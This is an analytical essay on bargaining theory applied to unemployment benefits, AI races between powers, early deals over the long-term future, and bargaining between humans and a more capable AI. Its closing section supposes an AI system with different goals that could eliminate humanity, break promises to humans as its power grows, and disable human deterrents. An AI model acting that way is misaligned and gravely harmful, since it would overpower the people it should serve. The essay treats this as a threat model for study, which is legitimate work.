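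A mediator was most useful when the players were very unequal, because they had no obvious figure to agree on and the mediator's proposal gave them one. When the players were equally strong, a mediator's proposal could lead to more conflict than their own demands. This suggests that two parties with very unequal power could gain from agreeing on a method of division before making demands, even if the method favours neither of them.

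### Unemployment benefits and wages

In wage models, too, the disagreement point could be either the worker's unemployment or continued bargaining over pay. In 2008, the economists Robert Hall and Paul Milgrom argued that it is usually continued bargaining. A firm that has found a suitable worker and a worker who has found a suitable job would both lose a great deal by parting, so neither can credibly threaten to leave, but both can credibly threaten to delay an agreement. The wage therefore depends mainly on what they would lose from the delay.

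Hall and Milgrom also used their argument to explain why employment falls so much in recessions. If unemployment were the disagreement point, wages would drop sharply when other jobs became scarce, and cheaper labour would give firms a reason to keep hiring. If the cost of delay matters more, wages fall less in a recession and hiring falls more. Hall and Milgrom also allowed for some risk that the talks would collapse, so unemployment still had some influence on wages.

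*Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, by Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, uses four large reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria to test how much the prospect of unemployment affects wages. The reforms changed what people who had jobs at the time could expect if they lost or left them. If employers and workers were splitting the gains from employment relative to that fallback, wages should have changed too.

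The estimated rise in wages was less than one cent for each extra dollar of benefits, and Jäger and colleagues could rule out a rise of more than three cents. The standard Nash bargaining model predicted a rise of 24 to 48 cents.

The result was the same for workers with low wages, workers who would probably have stayed unemployed for a long time, people who changed jobs, and people who had recently been unemployed. This makes it harder to argue that benefits were too remote from the workers' lives to matter, because people who have just been living on benefits have good reason to know what they are worth.

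On the second view, the result is unsurprising. Most workers would rather keep their jobs than live on benefits, so a slight rise in benefits doesn't make a threat to quit credible. It also doesn't usually change the impasse payoff, because an employee arguing about a pay rise keeps receiving the old wage.

The breakdown payoffs are harder to reconcile with these figures. If the model's 24 to 48 cents is the response when the risk of breakdown is the only reason to settle, the response shrinks to λ/(λ + ρ) of that amount when the parties also discount the future, where λ is the breakdown rate and ρ the discount rate. A response of three cents would require λ to be between a fifteenth and a seventh of ρ. At a discount rate of 5% a year, wage talks would then break down and leave the worker unemployed no more than once in 140 years of continuous bargaining. That may be possible for a secure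 employee, but it seems low for someone who has only just found work.

A simpler explanation is that many employers do not bargain over individual wages. A firm may post a wage and hire whoever accepts it, or follow a pay scale fixed by a collective agreement. Benefits could then have little effect on pay, but this would not show how two parties divide a gain when they do negotiate. Jäger and colleagues note that economists use the value of being out of work as the worker's outside option in models of posted wages as well as in bargaining models. They therefore conclude broadly that the evidence favours models that insulate wages from that value, whatever the mechanism.

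The Austrian figures also concern an alternative that most workers would not take, so they are relevant to the leader that could seize only 0.4. They are evidence against giving that leader 0.65 because of a war it would not start. They provide little evidence about the leader that could seize 0.6 and would do so if offered half. A comparable test for that leader would need to measure whether employers of workers with outside job offers better than their current pay matched the offer or paid the offer plus half of the remaining surplus.

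### From students and employees to states and AI systems

The laboratory and Austrian results differ, which matters when applying them elsewhere. Students who could see their alternatives on screen responded to them even when they were worth less than half of the amount being divided. Employees with much more at stake showed no response that Jäger and colleagues could detect. The difference probably has less to do with the size of the stakes than with what happens if nobody agrees. Students who failed to agree were certain to receive their no-deal payoffs within two minutes, whereas a disagreement about pay rarely ends in unemployment. A leader and a trailing party could resemble either the students or the employees, depending on how likely their talks are to collapse.

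The small stakes matter more for the equal splits. In Anbarci and Feltovich's experiment, a player whose no-deal payoff was 0.6 of the total would have lost £1 by accepting half. A government might be less willing to give up a tenth of everything it could have in the long run. It might also answer to citizens who would rather fight than accept a division they thought unjust. We cannot tell from experiments with individual players which effect would be stronger.

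The meaning of an equal division is also less clear. Two students who have never met have an obvious claim to half each. But if the leader were a state with four times the trailing party's population, equal shares per person would give it 0.8, which is more than either view gives it in the main example, while equal shares per state would give it 0.5. Each party could sincerely appeal to equality and still demand a share that the other would refuse.

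Experience may make bargainers less inclined to split equally. Anbarci and Feltovich found slightly stronger responses to the no-deal payoffs in the last rounds than in the first, though the evidence for a change was weak. Professional negotiators have far more practice than students who bargain five times in an afternoon, so the effect may be larger for them.

With AI systems, even the direction of the error is uncertain. A system trained on human writing might pick up the human preference for equal splits, while one trained to get the best possible deal might exploit its alternatives more fully than any of these students did. Developers could test this by giving the same system an alternative worth 0.3, once where it gets the alternative only by choosing to leave and once where it gets it when a breakdown is forced. If the system asks for half in both cases, it is more likely to be following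 a norm of equal division than the theory, and its agreement with deal-me-out in the first case would not show that it had judged the threat to leave as empty.

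## Dividing the long-term future before, during and after a decisive lead

Two parties could negotiate over the long-term future before either has a lead, while one is visibly ahead, or after its lead is secure. The no-deal payoffs and the ways the talks could fail differ between these stages.

### Before anyone knows who will lead

Suppose two parties are racing to build a technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage. The first has a 55% chance of winning and the second 45%. The winner could then take 0.9 of the total, wasting 0.1 and leaving the loser with nothing. Without a deal, the first party can expect 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495 and the second 0.405. If these are the disagreement payoffs, splitting the remaining 0.1 equally gives shares of 0.545 and 0.455. If the race is instead an option that a party takes by walking out, neither party's option is worth more than half, so each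 gets 0.5.

The first answer fits a real race better because, as in Tomasik's example, the race goes on during the talks. Impatience reduced the effect in the earlier formula for the impasse payoff, but it doesn't here, because the parties are dividing resources that nobody can use until much later. Signing a month later doesn't postpone the benefits and only gives the race another month in which to end.

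Even on the second view, the favourite has no reason to accept half while the race continues, because it could refuse every offer until the race is over and bargain then. Under deal-me-out, the winner would get 0.9 and the loser 0.1, so the favourite can expect 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.54 by waiting. The two views therefore give almost the same shares at this stage.

An equal split becomes more plausible if both parties first stop racing and each can check that the other has stopped. Resuming the race would then be a deliberate exit, worth less than half to either of them. This gives the weaker party a reason to ask for a pause before discussing shares. But the pause helps the weaker party only if resuming the race would end the talks. If the parties could keep negotiating while they raced, the favourite could again expect 0.54, and the weaker party would have to offer it that much.

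### Forethought's case for an early deal

In the race above, the parties are indifferent to risk, so a deal saves only the 0.1 that a takeover would waste. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, bases its argument for early deals on risk aversion instead. In its main example, the US and China control 10 units of resources each. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls back to 1. Each side values resources by their logarithm, so every tenfold increase is worth the same. If the odds are even, each side values the race the same as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an equal division would give it 5,000.

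Forethought calculates how the gain from a deal shrinks as the odds become more uneven, but it doesn't apply the two views of bargaining. The last two columns below do so, counting the 10,000 units as 1 and assuming that an impasse without a race would leave both sides with what they have now:

| US chance of winning | What the race is worth to the US | Gain from a deal | US share if the race is an outside option | US share if the race is the disagreement point |
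|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Forethought points out that the US would prefer an equal split to the race if its chance of winning were below about 92.5%. The race becomes a binding outside option at the same threshold. But a party that prefers half to racing may still be able to get more than half. If the race continues during the talks and the US has a 90% chance of winning, the Nash solution gives it 0.88, because China is much keener to avoid a race it would probably lose.

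Forethought also argues that the two sides should sign a deal as early as possible. If they share the same information and update on it correctly, neither can expect the odds to move in a particular direction. The odds will still move, though, and a move away from even odds reduces the gain from a deal by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it. Suppose the US has an 80% chance today and is equally likely to have a 95% or a 65% chance next year. The gain from a deal is 0.84 today but averages 0.66 next year.

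The side that is ahead may still want to wait. Suppose the parties always split the gain in resources equally, as Forethought does for illustration. The US would get 0.58 today, and either 0.82 or 0.52 next year. On the logarithmic scale, that gamble is worth as much to the US as a certain 0.65, so it would turn down 0.58. China would get 0.42 today, but waiting is worth only 0.30 to it. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives the US between 0.65 and 0.70 today to waiting. Forethought concludes that the weaker side can always offer the stronger one enough to sign early.

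This argument assumes the two sides agree on the odds. Suppose that in the linear race each side thinks it has a 60% chance of winning 0.9. Neither will accept less than 0.54, and no division can give both that much. Strong risk aversion makes this overconfidence less likely to prevent a deal. In Forethought's example, two sides that were each 60% sure of winning would value the race at only about 0.025, so many divisions would be acceptable to both.

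Forethought compares early deals to agreements behind a veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules for society without knowing what position they will have in it. Forethought expects threat points and outside options to determine more of the outcome once the parties know their positions. But even before the race is decided, a deal depends on what would happen without it. The weaker party gets half only if the odds of winning are close to even or the race is an outside option that neither party would take.

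### Monitoring and enforcing an early deal

The eventual winner of the race would have a strong reason to break the deal. In the linear race, it would gain 0.4 by abandoning an equal split and seizing 0.9, so a penalty would have to lower its payoff by at least that much to deter it. Forethought accepts that sanctions and a bad reputation would matter little to a party that could take nearly everything, and that no stronger power exists to enforce the agreement.

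One of its proposals is to keep either party from reaching that position. The two would grow in proportion, monitor each other's resources and capabilities, and retaliate against small breaches. This requires that each can observe the other's growth, that no single breach is decisive, and that both care enough about future cooperation. For example, at a discount rate of 5%, a breach that gains a party 0.02 immediately but reduces its income by 0.005 a year from then on is not worthwhile, because the lost income is worth 0.1 today.

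The SALT and START nuclear treaties relied on similar monitoring, with satellites and on-site inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty went further and limited defences, so each side stayed vulnerable to the other. Forethought suggests that two AI powers might likewise leave each other a way to disable their systems. It sees the main weakness of this approach as the risk that one party might secretly build up the decisive technology.

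AI systems could also deter either party from breaking the deal. Each party could authorize them to retaliate even when doing so no longer served its interests, or to damage its own resources if it broke the terms. The other party would still have to verify that these systems worked as described. The two powers could also build a joint AI-controlled force strong enough to enforce the deal, or merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy, so that each depended on the other. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture of these methods would work, but it accepts that political leaders might find them too strange or untested.

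A temporary deal is easier to sign than a permanent one. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But if two powers agreed to share resources for only 20 years, most of the long-term future would still be in dispute. They would renegotiate from whatever positions they held when the deal expired, so each would have a reason to race for the stronger position.

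The most important objection to early deals is that people would make irreversible decisions before they understood them. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests testing whether the parties understand what they are signing, limiting how much of their future resources they can commit, and letting an impartial body cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what people could have known at the time.

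Forethought discusses these safeguards mainly for deals between individuals, and they would be harder to use between great powers. If bad deals could be cancelled, the winner of the race could get out of a deal by claiming that the original terms had been a mistake. If a deal covered only a tenth of the total, the parties would still have to fight or bargain over the rest.

### While a lead is visible but not secure

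Once one party is visibly ahead, its share depends on what it can gain by waiting. Suppose that it can't yet seize anything. With probability h, its lead becomes secure before the other party catches up, and it can then seize 0.9 and leave the other with nothing. Otherwise, the two draw level and divide the total equally. If waiting costs neither of them anything, a deal today has to give each party what it expects from a later deal. The leader's share is then 0.5 + 0.4h under deal-me-out and 0.5 + 0.45h under split-the-difference:

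| Chance that the lead becomes secure | Leader's share under deal-me-out | Leader's share under split-the-difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.545 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.905 |

At this stage, the chance that the lead will become secure affects the division far more than the choice between the two views does. The parties may disagree about this chance even if both know exactly how far ahead the leader is today.

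*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report from the American research institute RAND, uses an economic model to examine when a temporary lead in AI becomes self-reinforcing. In the model, two blocs differ in the quality of their AI technology, how widely they use it, how much hardware they have and, in some versions, how much other capital they have. Better technology encourages wider use, and experience from wider use improves the technology. Economic gains also pay for more hardware. But imitation and the spread of knowledge close the gaps between the blocs.

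In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, imitation and other forces reduce the gaps in technology and use by 20% a year. But each gap also adds to the other at a rate of 0.9. If hardware imposes no limit and both gaps are 1 on the model's logarithmic scale, then

yearly change in each gap = −0.2 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.7

Both gaps therefore double in about a year. In another case, the gaps shrink by 25% a year and their effects on each other are only 0.05 and 0.1, so both gaps close. In general, a lead can grow even when imitation reduces each gap, provided the product of the two cross-effects is larger than the product of the two rates of decline.

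Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters and a head start of between 3 and 24 months. The blocs converged in about a fifth of them, and the length of the head start hardly changed that share. With a three-month head start, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs if capital adjusted quickly and in 39% if it adjusted slowly. With a 24-month head start, those figures rose to 62% and 58%.

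These percentages depend heavily on the range from which Sytsma drew one parameter, the rate at which a technological lead grows or shrinks by itself. He drew values from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight were positive. Of the runs that ended with a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive value. The percentages are therefore not real-world probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts. The model also does not establish how likely it is that better AI will speed up AI research enough to make a lead grow by itself.

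The results on timing are more useful for bargaining. Sytsma tested what happened if the follower began to obstruct the leader once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases when the technological lead did not reinforce itself, but in only 12% when it did. In the self-reinforcing cases, they worked about twice as often if they began early enough. A follower that can still slow the leader down can offer not to do so in exchange for a larger share, but it may soon lose that ability.

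Sytsma also warns that economic dominance doesn't by itself allow a leader to coerce anyone. A leader with a hundred times the follower's income would have 99% of their combined income without seizing anything. If the two were bargaining over resources that growth would give the leader anyway, that 99% would be the leader's impasse payoff. Impasse would waste nothing, so parties that valued resources linearly would have no gain to split, and both views would give the leader 0.99.

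### How long leads in AI last

Leads between AI companies have been short. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, reported that GPT-4 topped Epoch's index of model capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder, the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. If a company needed an unbroken lead of six months to secure its position, no lead since GPT-4's would have come close.

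The top of the index has kept changing. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. These rankings may miss a lead that a company has built with unreleased models.

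The lead between countries has lasted much longer. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. A negotiator for an American company should therefore expect rivals to catch up soon, while one for the American government has more reason to expect to stay ahead.

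Recent measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI models differ. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who put the difference in benchmark scores at a record low of 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described a gap that might grow to nine months as Chinese developers lost access to chips and found American models harder to copy. On the index it cites, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47. The two reports use different benchmarks, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between them reflects a real change in the gap.

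The leader can also affect how long its lead lasts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't build on American work. Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models, proven techniques and published research. If American companies held back new models for longer, their competitors would have less to learn from, so the lead might survive the delay. Slowing down as part of a deal could therefore shrink the US lead less than one might expect.

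If the gap stays at seven months, the leader will get any decisive technology seven months before the follower. This lead will increase its share of the future only if it can use those months to secure its position. Computing power may be a better guide to whether the gap will grow. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In Sytsma's model, a hardware advantage can grow when the leader spends its extra income on more hardware.

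### After the lead has become secure

Suppose the leader can now seize 0.99 and leave the trailing party with nothing. As before, the trailing party gets 0.01 under deal-me-out and 0.005 under split-the-difference. If the two were dividing the Milky Way, which has at least 100 billion stars, that difference of 0.005 would be at least 500 million stars.

How much this matters to the trailing party depends on what it wants. Each country has 10 units today on the scale of Forethought's example, where 0.01 is 100 units and 0.005 is 50. A government that mainly wanted security and comfort for its citizens might be satisfied with either. But a party that valued each additional star as much as the last would lose half the value it could hope to get.

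The leader may also be able to keep nearly all of the 0.01. If it can make a final offer, it could demand 0.9999, and the trailing party would still do better by accepting than by refusing and getting nothing. With a secure lead, a final offer is easier to make, because the leader can attack quickly and has less to fear from retaliation.

Even without binding itself, the leader may do better than deal-me-out predicts. A seizure would now waste only 0.01. With that waste and a discount factor of 0.99, the leader gets 0.995 in Watson's model. Deal-me-out is a good approximation only if the discount factor is above about 0.995.

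With so little left to bargain over, the leader's generosity could matter more than either theory. A leader that gave the trailing party 2% of the total would leave it with twice as much as it would get under deal-me-out. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, roughly 6% of what their wealth could earn. A leader that gave away the same share would easily exceed both theories' predictions, but it might not give any of it to a former rival.

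### Compromise, threats and concentrated power

MacAskill and Moorhouse think compromise between people with different values is the most likely way to reach a future close to the best possible, though only under the right conditions. In one of their examples, most people have ordinary ideas of a good life and a smaller group wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the smaller group takes every other reachable galaxy, both can get nearly everything they want.

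MacAskill and Moorhouse think groups gain much less from trade if they all want as many resources as possible, unless they can find something that serves each group's values. Tomasik's example is staples with paperclips inside them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's is a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. They add that timing matters, because people may settle for modest goods while they are relatively poor but may want as much as possible of whatever is left once they are very rich.

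Threats could undo these gains. In another example, Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her resources. If Alice would gain nothing by carrying out the threat, it is as empty as the policeman's threat to report the thief. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make contracts much easier to enforce, and the same technology might let Alice commit to her threat. Methods that make an early deal between great powers more secure could therefore also make extortion more effective.

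MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that using even a small part of the world's resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the value of the future, if bad outcomes count for more than good ones. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats and may lose resources to those who do. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied the subject closely and that little public writing on it exists, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely.

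Concentrated power is another obstacle to compromise. If only a few people can bargain, their values are less likely to include the ones that matter most. On either view of bargaining, a party with a secure lead decides how to use at least 99% of the total. An early deal that gave each party about half would keep more values represented, which is one reason Forethought gives for supporting such deals.

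### Humans and a stronger AI system

The same reasoning applies to bargaining between humans and an AI system that has different goals and could eliminate humanity. The system would lose something by fighting, so it might prefer to negotiate. One argument for expecting a peaceful settlement is that humans could ask for compensation up to the amount the system would lose by removing them.

Let this cost be c, as a share of everything the system could get with humanity's agreement. It would get 1 − c by force and would never accept less than that in a deal, so humans can get c at most. If humans would get nothing from a conflict, the possible deals give them anything from 0 to c. How much of this range they get depends on the kind of bargaining:

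| Kind of bargaining | Share for humans | If c is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside option principle | c | 0.01 |
| Split-the-difference | c/2 | 0.005 |
| Final offer by the AI system | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

The claim that humans can ask for the whole cost of removing them is therefore correct as an upper limit, but they would get that much only under the outside option principle. (If c were more than half, the system's option would not bind, and the principle would give humans half.)

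A capable system may lose little by removing humans. Its losses would include the effort of fighting, anything humans could destroy, and whatever they would contribute under a deal. The system might need far fewer resources to spread a dangerous pathogen or destroy food supplies than humans need to live. If humans could credibly threaten to destroy another 0.01 of the total when attacked, their share would rise by 0.01 under the outside option principle and by 0.005 under split-the-difference.

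A small share of the long-term future might still be an enormous amount, but humans would need much of it early. Farming alone uses 44% of the world's habitable land today. Even at Bangladesh's population density, housing the present population would take about a twentieth of all land. A system trying to expand into space would also value the Earth's resources most at the beginning, because a slower start could reduce everything it obtained later. A deal worth 0.01 of the whole future might therefore not give humans enough of what they needed in the first decades.

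As the system became more capable, it would probably also lose less by removing humans. If this loss fell from 0.05 to 0.01, the share that humans could demand would fall by the same amount under the outside option principle, and from 0.025 to 0.005 under split-the-difference. A system that had promised humans the larger share would then gain by breaking its promise, unless humans could still punish it. Humans would therefore have to secure a means of punishment while they were still strong enough to insist on one. This could be a device that destroyed resources if the system attacked, but it would protect humans only until the system could disable it.
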